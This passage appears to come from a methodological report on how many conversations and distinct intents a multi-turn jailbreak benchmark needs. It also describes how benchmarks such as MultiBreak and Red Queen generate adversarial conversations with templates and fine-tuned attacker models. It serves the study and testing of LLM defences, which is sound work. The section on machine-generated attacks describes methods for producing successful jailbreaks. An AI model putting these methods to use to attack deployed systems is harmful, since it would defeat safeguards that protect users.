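Benchmark papers usually compare more than two defences. Ten defences make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* guards against this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. The difference between any two defences must then reach p < 0.0011 to count as significant, and the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.26.

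Testing by category has the same problem and a worse one, because each category needs enough conversations of its own. MultiBreak has 26 fine-grained harm categories. The table below applies the correction to the worked case, assuming the true rates in every comparison are 24.0% and 18.1%.

| Claim | Conversations per defence, independent samples | Conversations per defence, paired with 12% discordant |
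|---|---|---|
| One defence is better than another | 746 | 270 |
| Nine defences each differ from an established one | 1,240 | 450 |
| Every two of ten defences differ | 1,600 | 580 |
| One defence is better than another in each of 26 categories | 38,400 | 14,000 |

The correction roughly doubles the number of conversations, but most of the increase in the last row comes from repeating the test 26 times. The row for ten defences is unrealistic, since ten defences can't all be 5.9 points apart from each other. If their ASRs were evenly spaced from 10% to 30%, neighbours would differ by 2.2 points. Telling two neighbours apart near the middle of the range would take about 5,000 conversations per defence without the correction and 11,000 with it. An evaluator who only wants to identify a group of good defences needs far fewer conversations.

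*PolyRoute* (2026) is a benchmark for systems that route requests in twelve languages. Its 322 test items separated 55 of the 78 pairs of systems on its leaderboard at the 1% level, and 48 after a Bonferroni correction. The benchmark does not rank systems by language because each language has only about 26 items. Even for two systems that disagree on a quarter of items, the gap within one language would have to be about 34 points to be detectable.

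MultiBreak averages about 400 conversations per fine-grained category. If ASRs are near 20% and the significance threshold is corrected for 26 tests, that is enough to detect a gap of about 11 points between two defences whose outcomes are unrelated, whether the test is paired or unpaired. If the defences tend to fail on the same conversations, a paired test can detect a smaller gap. However, the categories vary in size. High-risk advice on subjects such as medicine and law makes up 24.8% of the set, while sexual and adult content makes up 2.3%, or about 240 conversations.

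Song and colleagues report that high-risk advice, adult content and harmful speech had the highest proportions of successful jailbreaks under the two defences. If they used a random sample of 225 conversations, only about five would have concerned adult content, compared with about 56 for high-risk advice, so the finding about high-risk advice is easier to believe. An evaluator can avoid overreading such results by choosing one overall comparison as the main test beforehand and treating the category results as hypotheses to check in a larger test.

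### Why 200 cases and 4,670 can both be right

Published advice on test size varies widely. In Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites, the power to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100. But Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *GuidedBench* that 200 cases are enough to tell attacks apart.

Kaur's audit used no information about the suites except their sizes. It applied the same assumed harm rates to all of them, although XSTest consists of harmless prompts that test for excessive refusal and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit's statistical test was also one-sided, meaning that it could detect only an improvement. It needs 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power, while the usual two-sided test needs 4,670 and would lower AdvBench's power from 22.6% to about 15%.

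Kaur simulated independent samples, whereas developers normally give both models the same prompts. Pairing the results by prompt would still leave AdvBench too small to detect the improvement reliably. Even if the old model also failed on every prompt where the improved model failed, 520 prompts would produce an average of 2.6 discordant pairs (prompts on which only one model fails), and the exact two-sided test requires at least six for a significant result.

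The audit's weak point is its assumed 1% rate. Kaur notes that few estimates have been published for leading models, and half of the suites had enough power when the assumed rate was 8%.

Huang and colleagues reached their number by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing cases at random from the test set to see how much the result varies. They drew 1,000 samples at each size from 10 to 200 cases. The 95% interval for an attack's ASR narrowed quickly up to about 100 cases and slowly after that, and its average width at 200 was 6.21 points. Since the attacks they compared typically differed by more than 10 points, they estimated the power of a pairwise comparison at above 90%.

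That figure does not apply to an ordinary ASR. GuidedBench scores each response by the share of checklist items it contains, with an average of 4.3 items per question, and these partial scores vary less than yes-or-no outcomes. The scores were also low, with the best attack at about 30%. For yes-or-no outcomes at an ASR of 50%, the interval from 200 cases would be about 14 points wide. A test with 200 independent conversations per defence has about 81% power to tell an ASR of 20% from 10%, but only 52% power to tell 50% from 40%.

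The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different gaps. Shrinking the gap from 10 points to half a point multiplies the required number of conversations by 400. But outcomes vary less at rates of 1% and 0.5% than at 50% and 40%, which divides the number by about 33. Together, these changes multiply it by about 12, from 385 in the first row of the table to 4,670 in the last. So 200 cases can be enough to separate a strong defence from a weak one, but they are far too few to separate two versions of a model that rarely fails.

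### Bounding one defence's failure rate

A developer may only need to show that a defence fails rarely enough, which usually takes fewer conversations than comparing methods. Suppose a defence withstands all 520 prompts in a test. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^520. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.57%, so 0.57% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The *rule of three* approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials. Zero failures in 2,100 trials gives a bound of 0.14%, and getting the bound below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in the 520 prompts would raise the bound from 0.57% to about 0.9%.

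Suppose one defence fails on none of 520 prompts and another fails on three. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the first defence fails less than 0.57% of the time on prompts of this kind. But the p-value for the difference is about 0.25, so the test provides very little evidence that the first defence is better. If both had failed on none, one could still have a true failure rate ten times the other's.

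How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on the failure rates being compared. Kaur calculates that a run of 520 prompts without a failure is about 14 times more likely if the true rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times more likely if it is 0.05% than if it is 0.1%. The same test is therefore strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but barely helps distinguish 0.05% from 0.1%.

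The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, and attackers may write quite differently, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. But a developer can't present 0.57% as the failure rate in deployment.

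Showing that two defences are equally good is harder than either task, and a non-significant difference in a small test isn't enough to show it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines whether shrinking a model changes its accuracy, uses an *equivalence test* instead. The evaluator chooses a margin, such as 2 points, and declares the systems equivalent if a 90% confidence interval for the gap between them lies entirely within that margin.

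If the defences are truly equal and differ on 12% of conversations, this takes (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.12 / 0.02², or about 2,600 conversations. The paper's formula uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives about 1,850 conversations, but the power is then 60% when the true difference is zero, not the 80% the paper states. A company may therefore need a much larger test to show that replacing an expensive defence with a cheaper one loses no more than 2 points of safety than to detect a 6-point improvement.

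### What developers and researchers report

Readers can check these calculations only if the developer publishes the number of failures and the number of trials. Kaur did a preliminary review of nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, ranging from the GPT-4 technical report of 2023 to the Claude 4 system card of May 2025. Only one result in them gave both exact numbers for a yes-or-no harm rate, and none of the documents described how closely related the prompts were. The review predates the multi-turn results that Anthropic published in 2026, so it is evidence only about past practice.

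Without the number of conversations, readers can't tell how precise a failure rate is. A rate of 1% has a 95% interval of about 0.03% to 5.4% if it comes from 100 conversations, and 0.8% to 1.2% if it comes from 10,000. To compare an old model with a new one on the same conversations, readers also need to know how often only the old model failed and how often only the new one did. They can't work these out from the failure rates, but a system card could give them in one line.

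Some recent papers on defences report their results more carefully. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents that use software tools, gives the number of successes, the number of cases and a 95% interval for its test against an adaptive attacker. It specifies an exact McNemar test for any formal comparison, with a *Holm correction*, which applies the full Bonferroni correction only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. Its main tables still show rates without intervals, but it presents the differences between them as descriptive and claims no statistical significance.

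*Ajar* (2026) tests defences for AI agents on 97 tasks, measuring how much privilege each defence leaves open. The bootstrap intervals are computed by resampling whole tasks, because one mistake can affect every test within a task. They separate every defence from a simple baseline, but among the four defences that ran with both underlying models, every interval overlaps every other.

Two defences may still differ significantly even though their 95% intervals overlap. When two independent estimates have equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping only once the gap between the estimates is about 1.4 times the size needed for significance. The defences were also tested on the same tasks, so bootstrapping the task-by-task differences between two defences could separate some pairs whose individual intervals overlap, without more tasks.

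## How many distinct intents a benchmark needs

The sample sizes in the previous section hold only if the conversations are independent. Most multi-turn sets contain several conversations for each intent, and these tend to succeed or fail together, so such a set gives less information than the same number of independent conversations would.

The *intra-cluster correlation*, or ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations on the same intent. It is also the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between intents. At 0, two conversations on the same intent are no more alike than any other two, and at 1, every conversation on an intent has the same outcome. For example, a defence that fails in 20% of conversations overall has a ρ of about 0.06 if it fails 10% of the time on half of the intents and 30% on the other half. Its ρ is about 0.3 if it fails 64%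 of the time on a fifth of the intents and 9% on the rest.

### The design effect

When *m* conversations share an intent, the variance of their total number of failures has *m* terms for the single outcomes and *m*(*m* − 1) more for the pairs. Each of the pair terms is ρ times the variance of a single outcome. The *design effect* is the factor by which the pairs inflate the variance of the failure rate:

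design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent conversations that would carry the same information. With 1,000 conversations on 100 intents (10 per intent) and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the effective sample size is about 270.

Writing more conversations on the same 100 intents hardly helps. Twenty per intent, or 2,000 in total, would raise the effective size from 270 to 299. The effective size of a set with *I* intents cannot exceed *I*/ρ independent conversations, which is 333 here, no matter how many conversations each intent has. Spreading the 2,000 conversations over 200 intents, ten on each, would give an effective size of 541.

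Kaur applies the design effect to safety benchmarks whose prompts come in families of paraphrases. With 25 prompts per family and an assumed ρ of only 0.1, a benchmark's effective size is 29% of its nominal size. Kaur warns that the effective size is an approximation, and that an exact interval for a small number of failures should come from a model that includes the correlation directly.

An evaluator should not automatically adjust standard errors for clustering. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) disputes the common view that adjusting does no harm in large samples. Whether to adjust depends on how the researcher drew the sample. Suppose a population consists of 1,000 groups. If the researcher picks 100 groups at random and samples members only from those, the adjusted standard error is correct and the ordinary one is wrong. If the researcher samples members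 at random from the whole population, the ordinary standard error is correct, even when the adjusted one is much larger.

A benchmark's intents are a sample, like the 100 groups, because attackers have many goals that are not on the list. The harm categories usually aren't a sample, since an evaluator who reports on all 26 of MultiBreak's categories did not draw them from a longer list. Similarly, a company that cares only about a fixed list of 30 forbidden tasks, and tests all 30, doesn't need to allow for other intents.

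### How alike conversations on one intent are

No published measurement of ρ has turned up for differently worded conversations that share an intent. Several related measurements suggest a plausible range.

Some estimates of ρ come from capability tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, used results from Anthropic's models to compare the ordinary standard error with one that allows for related questions. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM asks each mathematics question in ten languages. The squared ratio of the adjusted standard error to the ordinary one is the design effect, which can be combined with the average group size to give an approximate ρ.

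| Test | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |

MGSM is the closest of the three to a set of reworded attacks, because each of its groups contains one question in different words. But it measures mathematical ability, which may be less sensitive to wording than a defence is.

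The closest measurement from safety testing comes from Feng and colleagues, who fitted Beta distributions to the results of repeated attacks. For a Beta distribution, ρ equals 1/(α + β + 1), and they found that common attacks often have an α below 1 and a β below 2, which puts ρ above 0.25. In their model, each try generates a new attack message for the same harmful request, much as a benchmark generates a new conversation for the same intent. However, all the tries use one attack method, and conversations that approach an intent in different ways are probably less alike.

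Repeated runs of an identical prompt give a rough upper limit on ρ, because they share the wording as well as the intent. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. On 68% of the prompts, the model made the same safety decision all 20 times. It refused 83.1% of the time overall, so if the runs had been independent, only about 2.5% of prompts would have been refused all 20 times. A Beta distribution that matches these figures has a ρ of about 0.65.

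MultiBreak allows a similar calculation, since Song and colleagues ran its conversations up to ten times each. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR rose from 68.2% after one try to 93.8% after ten. On GPT-4.1-mini, it rose only from 74.8% to 88.4%, so a minority of conversations kept failing. Beta distributions fitted to these figures give a ρ of about 0.46 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 for GPT-4.1-mini. Different conversations on one intent should be less alike than repeated runs of the same conversation, so their ρ should be lower. However, these figures describe models without a defence, and ρ may change when a developer adds one.

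A planning value of 0.3 therefore seems reasonable, and an evaluator can repeat the calculation with 0.1 and 0.5 to see whether the conclusion changes. Measuring ρ in a pilot run with several conversations per intent is better. Miller gives a formula for the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of outcomes in the same group. To estimate ρ, the evaluator squares the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one, subtracts 1 and divides by *m* − 1. Kaur asks developers to publish ρ and the effective sample size with every red-team result that finds no failures. Doing so would soon provide the missing measurements.

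### The number of intents a paired comparison needs

A paired comparison uses the difference between the outcomes of two defences, A and B, on each conversation. The difference is +1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails and 0 if the outcomes match. The relevant ρ is the correlation between these differences, which can differ greatly from the correlation between the outcomes.

Suppose defence B's chance of failure is six percentage points lower than defence A's on every intent. The differences then have a ρ of 0, even if some intents are much harder than others, because B helps equally on all of them. Now suppose B stops every attack on 6% of intents, on which A always failed, and matches A on the rest. The average improvement is the same, but the differences have a ρ of 1, and a second conversation on any intent adds nothing. Real comparisons are probably closer to the second case when the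 two defences work in different ways, for example when one was trained mostly on cybercrime requests.

A comparison that needs *n*₀ independent conversations needs *n*₀ × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*] intents if each intent has *m* conversations. The worked comparison of NBF-LLM and X-Boundary needed 270 independent conversations when the defences had different outcomes on 12% of them. The table gives the number of intents for that case, with the total number of conversations in brackets.

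| Conversations per intent | Intents needed if ρ of the differences is 0.1 | Intents needed if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 (270) | 270 (270) |
| 2 | 149 (298) | 176 (352) |
| 4 | 88 (352) | 129 (516) |
| 10 | 52 (520) | 100 (1,000) |
| 40 | 34 (1,360) | 86 (3,440) |

One conversation per intent always gives the smallest total number of conversations. Using several makes sense when a new intent costs much more than another conversation on an existing one, and the best number depends on those costs. However many conversations each intent gets, the benchmark still needs at least *n*₀ × ρ intents, which is 27 and 81 in the two columns.

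The minimum number of intents rises quickly as failures become rarer. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate takes 2,300 independent conversations per defence. With four conversations per intent and a ρ of 0.3, the benchmark needs about 1,100 intents.

### Counting the intents in existing sets

Song and colleagues counted the distinct intents in four earlier multi-turn sets and compared them with their own. Only MultiBreak has more than 1,100.

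| Set | Conversations | Unique intents | Conversations per unique intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 1,400 | 961 | 1.5 |
| MHJ | 537 | 406 | 1.3 |
| SafeDialBench | 2,037 | 1,078 | 1.9 |
| Red Queen | 56,000 | 656 | 85 |
| MultiBreak | 10,389 | 2,665 | 3.9 |

Fewer than half of Red Queen's 1,400 original intents were unique by this count. The MultiBreak figure is the number of single-turn intents that Song and colleagues used to generate conversations. They also started with 2,201 conversations adapted from earlier multi-turn sets. Those conversations appear to remain in the benchmark, so the real number of intents may be somewhat higher.

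They collected those single-turn intents from ten existing sets, and most of the prompts turned out to be near-duplicates.

| Single-turn set | Prompts | Unique intents | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakDetection | 2,067 | 853 | 41% |
| JBV28K | 2,000 | 1,004 | 50% |
| DoNotAnswer | 939 | 301 | 32% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 125 | 24% |
| SorryBench | 450 | 234 | 52% |
| LatentJailbreak | 416 | 14 | 3% |
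| HEx-PHI | 300 | 243 | 81% |
| HarmBench (part) | 200 | 155 | 78% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| JailbreakBench (part) | 55 | 43 | 78% |

Song and colleagues merged the ten sets and looked for duplicates using an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. They counted two intents as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.7.

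The counts depend on that threshold. At 0.8, fewer pairs would count as duplicates and more intents would survive, but Song and colleagues report results only for 0.7. The choice of embedding model matters too, because two models can give the same pair of sentences different similarities. (The main text and the appendix name different embedding models, so it is unclear which one produced the counts.)

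The order of the steps also affects the figures for individual sets. Song and colleagues merged the sets before removing similar prompts, and kept whichever version attacked models most successfully. A prompt in AdvBench could therefore be removed because HarmBench contained a similar one, so AdvBench on its own may contain more than 125 distinct intents. It is certainly repetitive, though, and Beyer and colleagues describe its prompts as simple in content and very similar in structure.

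Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition of a duplicate in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. To keep test conversations out of their training data, they removed any conversation whose full text, opening or closing turns, or first or last user message matched one in the training set. This avoids an arbitrary threshold and catches the overlap that arises when generators start from the same pool of examples. It would miss two requests for the same thing in different words, and duplicates of that kind matter most for ρ.

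Neither method measures statistical independence. Two intents with a similarity of 0.6 count as unique, yet a defence may respond to both in almost the same way. Intents with similar embeddings may also differ in the one detail that determines whether a request is harmful. The number of unique intents is a useful guide to the effective sample size, but measuring how much the intents overlap for a particular defence requires outcome data.

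### Red Queen against MultiBreak

Red Queen has more than five times as many conversations as MultiBreak but a quarter as many unique intents. The design effect makes it possible to compare the two benchmarks.

| ρ | Effective size of Red Queen | Effective size of MultiBreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56,000 | 10,389 |
| 0.05 | 10,700 | 9,070 |
| 0.1 | 5,930 | 8,050 |
| 0.3 | 2,130 | 5,560 |
| 0.5 | 1,300 | 4,240 |
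| 1 | 656 | 2,665 |

Red Queen gives a more precise estimate than MultiBreak only if ρ is below about 0.06, which is lower than any of the values above. At a ρ of 0.3, MultiBreak's effective sample size is 2.6 times Red Queen's, with less than a fifth as many conversations.

This comparison depends on how the intents were counted. If all 1,400 of Red Queen's original intents were distinct, its effective size at a ρ of 0.3 would double to about 4,400, and it would be larger than MultiBreak's at any ρ below about 0.19. MultiBreak's effective size would stay the same under this more generous count, because Song and colleagues removed near-duplicate intents before generating its conversations.

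The table, however, does not account for Red Queen's templates. Each of the 40 templates appears in 1,400 conversations, and a defence that recognises a template may block all 1,400 conversations that use it. If the evaluator treats the templates as a sample of the ways an attacker might write, they group the conversations a second way. At a ρ of 0.3, a correlation of only 0.01 between conversations that share a template would lower Red Queen's effective size from 2,130 to about 1,390, and a correlation of 0.05 would lower it to about 580.

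When Song and colleagues tested Red Queen, they drew one conversation at random for each intent and made sure the sample covered the different roles and lengths. This is a sensible way to choose 1,400 conversations. If ρ is 0.3 and we ignore the templates, the sample carries as much information as about 1,050 independent conversations. It keeps half of the full set's information with 2.5% of the runs.

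### Coverage and the mix of categories

A large effective size makes the measured failure rate precise only for the benchmark's own mix of intents. A developer would learn almost nothing about medical advice from 5,000 independent conversations about cybercrime. The range of subjects covered also affects a comparison whenever defences are better at some subjects than others.

The two defences tested on MultiBreak were uneven in this way. Without a defence, intrusion into computer systems was among the five categories with the highest ASRs, all at least 79%, but with either defence it was among the lowest. Attacks involving weapons and fraud also rarely succeeded against the defences, while high-risk advice stayed near the top. Song and colleagues describe this pattern without giving rates for each category, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were or calculate an average for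 a different mix of categories.

The mix of categories in MultiBreak depends partly on how easily attacks succeed. High-risk advice made up 8.2% of the intents that Song and colleagues collected but 24.8% of the final conversations, while fraud fell from 20.2% to 8.7%. High-risk advice therefore rose from seventh of nine categories to first, and fraud fell from first to joint fifth, which contradicts their statement that the overall order was preserved. They attribute the shift to differences in how hard each category is to attack. This is plausible, but it still means that the average ASR gives most weight to subjects on which models are weak.

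A shift of this size can change which defence looks better. Suppose defence A fails on 40% of conversations about high-risk advice and 12% of the rest, while defence B fails on 20% and 17%. (These rates are invented, but the shares in the table are MultiBreak's.)

| Share of high-risk advice | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2%, as in the collected intents | 14.3% | 17.2% |
| 24.8%, as in the final conversations | 18.9% | 17.7% |

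Method A does better than method B on the first mix but worse on the second. The ranking changes when high-risk advice makes up 20% of the set. Both results are correct for their mix, so a larger sample of each would only make the difference in ranking more certain.

The remedy is to measure each category separately and then combine the rates using weights chosen in advance, such as equal weights or the expected mix of attacks on a product. This reduces precision somewhat because a few conversations in small categories then count for more. If the variance is similar across categories, weighting MultiBreak to restore its original mix of intents would multiply the variance of the combined rate by about 1.3, and giving its nine broad categories equal weight would multiply it by about 1.7. MultiBreak is large enough for either increase to be acceptable.

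Reweighting can't help with missing intents. Of the 3,010 intents that remained after de-duplication, 345 do not appear in MultiBreak. Since the set keeps only conversations that succeeded against other models, the missing intents are probably ones where attacks on those models failed. Testing on MultiBreak would not reveal that a defence had made these intents easier to attack. The earlier multi-turn sets have little or nothing on some subjects, including unsafe medical guidance and dangerous technical advice.

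Beyer and colleagues point out another gap, which is that the common single-turn sets are in English even though a model can be safe in one language and unsafe in another. An evaluator could add thousands of English intents without learning whether a model is safe in other languages.

### What 537 and 10,389 conversations leave for each category

If MHJ's 537 conversations were spread evenly over 26 categories, each category would have about 21 conversations covering about 16 intents. A defence that failed on 4 of 21 would have an observed failure rate of 19%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 42%. If two defences were compared in a single category on independent samples of this size, and one had a failure rate of 20%, the other's would have to be about 59% for the comparison to have 80% power.

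MultiBreak's 10,389 conversations leave about 400 for each category, on about 100 intents. If those 400 were independent, they could distinguish a failure rate of 20% from one of about 28%. If conversations on the same intent are correlated with a ρ of 0.3, the 400 provide as much information as about 214 independent ones, and the higher rate has to be about 32% to be distinguishable. Correcting for tests on all 26 categories raises the required gap to about 11 points if the conversations are independent and about 15 if they are correlated.

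MultiBreak is large enough to detect big differences between defences in a category of average size, but MHJ is not. Neither is large enough to rank defences within every category when they differ by only a few points. This assumes that intents are split evenly across categories, which is the best case, and several of MultiBreak's categories are much smaller than average. An evaluator who cares about one subject, such as self-harm, would do better to write a few hundred new intents on it than to run a larger general set.

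### What the diversity score measures

Song and colleagues summarise the coverage of each set with a diversity score. If *p*ᵢ is the share of conversations in category *i*, the score is

D = −(Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log 26

The sum is the *entropy* of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly items are spread. Dividing it by log 26 gives a score, D, between 0, when every conversation is in one category, and 1, when all 26 categories are the same size. The score is easier to interpret as the number of equally common categories that would produce it, which is 26 to the power D. MultiBreak's 0.942 corresponds to between 21 and 22 categories. The equivalents are about 16 for CoSafe (0.843), 14 for MHJ (0.810), 12 for SafeDialBench (0.762) and 9 for Red Queen (0.680).

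The score doesn't depend on the size of the set or the number of intents. Twenty-six conversations, one in each category, would score a perfect 1, as would a thousand copies of them. The 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized were spread evenly, with ten in each of 16 categories, but some were not harmful.

The score also measures only the variety of subjects. Song and colleagues sorted MultiBreak's conversations into seven types of attack too. About 56% rely on gradual escalation over several turns and 36% on role-play or an invented scene, about 91% in total. The same formula applied to the seven types gives a score of only 0.51, equivalent to fewer than three equally common types. Two of the types have only 34 and 27 conversations. If one defence failed on 7 of the 34 and another failed on 12, the difference would not be statistically significant.

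A MultiBreak ranking therefore mostly measures how well defences handle two kinds of attack. If a defence detects escalation well but misses requests hidden by unusual encodings, the weakness would barely lower its average. The same weighting used for subjects could correct for attack types, but the rare types have so few conversations that the result would be very imprecise.

Existing sets of attacks also tend to concentrate on particular tactics, according to Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler. One of the sets they used consists mainly of conversations in which the user adopts a persona. To get broader coverage, they combined several published sets with synthetic conversations, which gave them 5,856 attacks across seven strategies. Combining sets helps cover more tactics, but it adds fewer intents than the totals suggest if the sets borrowed from the same sources.

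### Distance from real traffic

An evaluator could cover all 26 categories and all seven attack types and still use intents that no real attacker has. Kaur provides some evidence on this by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations.

Kaur measured similarity by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and by sentence embeddings. The average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.18 by shared words and 0.19 by embeddings, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and user queries. On measures that compare whole collections, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries. Running both therefore does not guarantee that the result in deployment would fall between the two benchmark results.

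Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison can't show that the benchmarks are poor models of attacks. Some of the gap is also expected, because ordinary queries cover so many subjects that most of them are probably very different from one another. Both benchmarks are single-turn, so the figures don't describe MultiBreak or any other multi-turn set.

Kaur's logical point holds without any measurement. Suppose a defence fails only on one kind of request, which is very rare in the benchmark but very common in deployment. The benchmark could record no failures in thousands of trials while the deployed system failed most of the time. An evaluator needs some reason to believe the test resembles the attacks the system will face, and a larger effective sample size does not provide one.

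A benchmark could be checked by comparing it with a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public collection and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Beyer and colleagues suggest searching WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for users who were seeking harmful information. Those intents would come from real people, although users who knew their conversations might be published may not be typical attackers.

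## Generating adversarial conversations by machine

A benchmark with a thousand or more intents usually needs several thousand conversations, and people write them slowly. Researchers therefore fill in templates by machine, prompt a general-purpose model to write conversations, or train a model for the job. The choice affects how varied the conversations are and which systems look safe on them.

### Templates and prompted models

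*Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) built its conversations from templates. A Llama model wrote 40 scenarios that lead up to a harmful request, mostly over three to five turns. The requests came from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions in 14 categories. Jiang and colleagues grouped similar questions, chose 100 from each category and had GPT-4o reduce each one to a short harmful action. Putting every action into every scenario makes it easy to generate many conversations, since each new action adds 40, but the results then depend on a small number of scenarios. On Llama 3 70B, for example, the attack success rate was 52% for the three-turn versions and 77% for the five-turn ones. On GPT-4o, the three-turn versions succeeded more often than the four-turn ones (88% versus 73%).

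Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CoSafe*, started from the same collection and also took 100 questions from each category, but had GPT-4 write a separate three-turn dialogue around each one. When GPT-4 refused, they edited the prompt by hand. The 1,400 dialogues cost about $400. Each has its own wording, but they all share GPT-4's style. With the extra turns, the share of harmful responses rose on three of the five models tested, for instance from 14.5% to 39.4% on Llama 2, but fell from 34.9% to 11% on Llama 3.

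*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) is harder to classify. Song and colleagues describe it as synthetic data from prompted models, but Cao and colleagues say that human annotators wrote the user's side of every dialogue. Three models (GPT-4, Doubao and ChatGLM) played the assistant, so that the dialogues would not all follow one model's habits. Cao and colleagues checked the effect of mixing models on samples of 600 dialogues. In the mixed sample, 98% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 97% for Doubao alone, 93% for GPT-4 and 84% for ChatGLM. Mixing therefore avoided ChatGLM's repetitiveness but was barely better than using Doubao alone.

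### How MultiBreak builds its conversations

MultiBreak comes from a loop in which models write conversations, other models test them, and the writing models then train on the ones that succeeded. Song and colleagues first pooled existing single-turn and multi-turn sets and removed near-duplicates. They ran the multi-turn conversations against seven closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and dropped those that rarely succeeded. Conversations from CoSafe and SafeDialBench had to succeed against at least two of the seven models. For Red Queen and MHJ, the threshold was a success rate of 0.35. This left 2,201 multi-turn conversations, plus 3,010 single-turn intents for which the loop would write new conversations.

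To generate new conversations, Song and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the conversations collected so far. They did this because models that are only prompted often refuse to write attacks or drift from the intent. On Mistral-7B, conversations succeeded 2% of the time when a prompted model wrote them and 25% when a fine-tuned model did. For each intent, a fine-tuned model writes three conversations, each with a random length of two to six turns.

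Four open models, from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, then respond to each conversation. Two judges, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini, rate the responses, which gives eight verdicts. (The paper's diagram mentions five models and three judges, and the third judge may be a simple refusal detector that discards some conversations outright.) Three measures decide what happens next:

- Success is the share of verdicts that count the response as harmful, with a threshold of 0.75.
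- Disagreement is the standard deviation of the verdicts, with a threshold of 0.2.
- Faithfulness is the embedding similarity between the conversation and its intent, with a threshold of 0.5.

If one of eight yes-or-no verdicts differs from the rest, the standard deviation is already 0.33, so the disagreement threshold excludes only unanimous results. The following table shows what the rules amount to in practice.

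| "Harmful" verdicts out of 8 | Faithfulness of 0.5 or more | Faithfulness below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | Accept | Discard |
| 1 to 5 | Rewrite | Discard |
| 0 | Discard | Discard |

A Qwen model writes 5 to 10 alternative versions of each conversation marked for rewriting, and versions that reach the success threshold also enter the set. Accepted conversations join the training data and their intents leave the pool, so the next round concentrates on intents that don't yet have an accepted conversation. The generators' success rate rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. By the end, the set had grown from 2,201 to 10,389 conversations, adding about three for each of the 2,665 intents that the loop used successfully.

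### Results on the finished set

Song and colleagues ran MultiBreak and four earlier sets against five models. They used the English half of SafeDialBench and one conversation per intent from Red Queen. The table gives ASR@1 in per cent, judged first by Llama Guard and then by GPT-4o-mini.

| Set | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
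| CoSafe | 12.7 / 23.5 | 7.9 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 45.6 | 5.9 / 55.7 | 1.9 / 55.2 |
| MHJ | 29.3 / 4.8 | 43.7 / 16.8 | 48.8 / 51.2 | 40.1 / 67.8 | 40.2 / 70.1 |
| SafeDialBench | 10.0 / 22.6 | 14.8 / 42.6 | 11.8 / 40.5 | 14.2 / 63.2 | 7.8 / 63.9 |
| Red Queen | 18.5 / 2.9 | 17.8 / 10.9 | 7.0 / 7.9 | 11.9 / 38.3 | 6.2 / 58.2 |
| MultiBreak | 83.3 / 26.6 | 81.1 / 48.0 | 68.2 / 63.0 | 67.7 / 69.6 | 74.8 / 80.4 |

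MultiBreak has the highest attack success rate (ASR) in all ten combinations of model and judge. The paper's abstract reports that it leads the next best set by 54.0 points on the DeepSeek model and 34.6 on GPT-4.1-mini, both with Llama Guard as the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, those leads shrink to 3.1 and 10.3 points.

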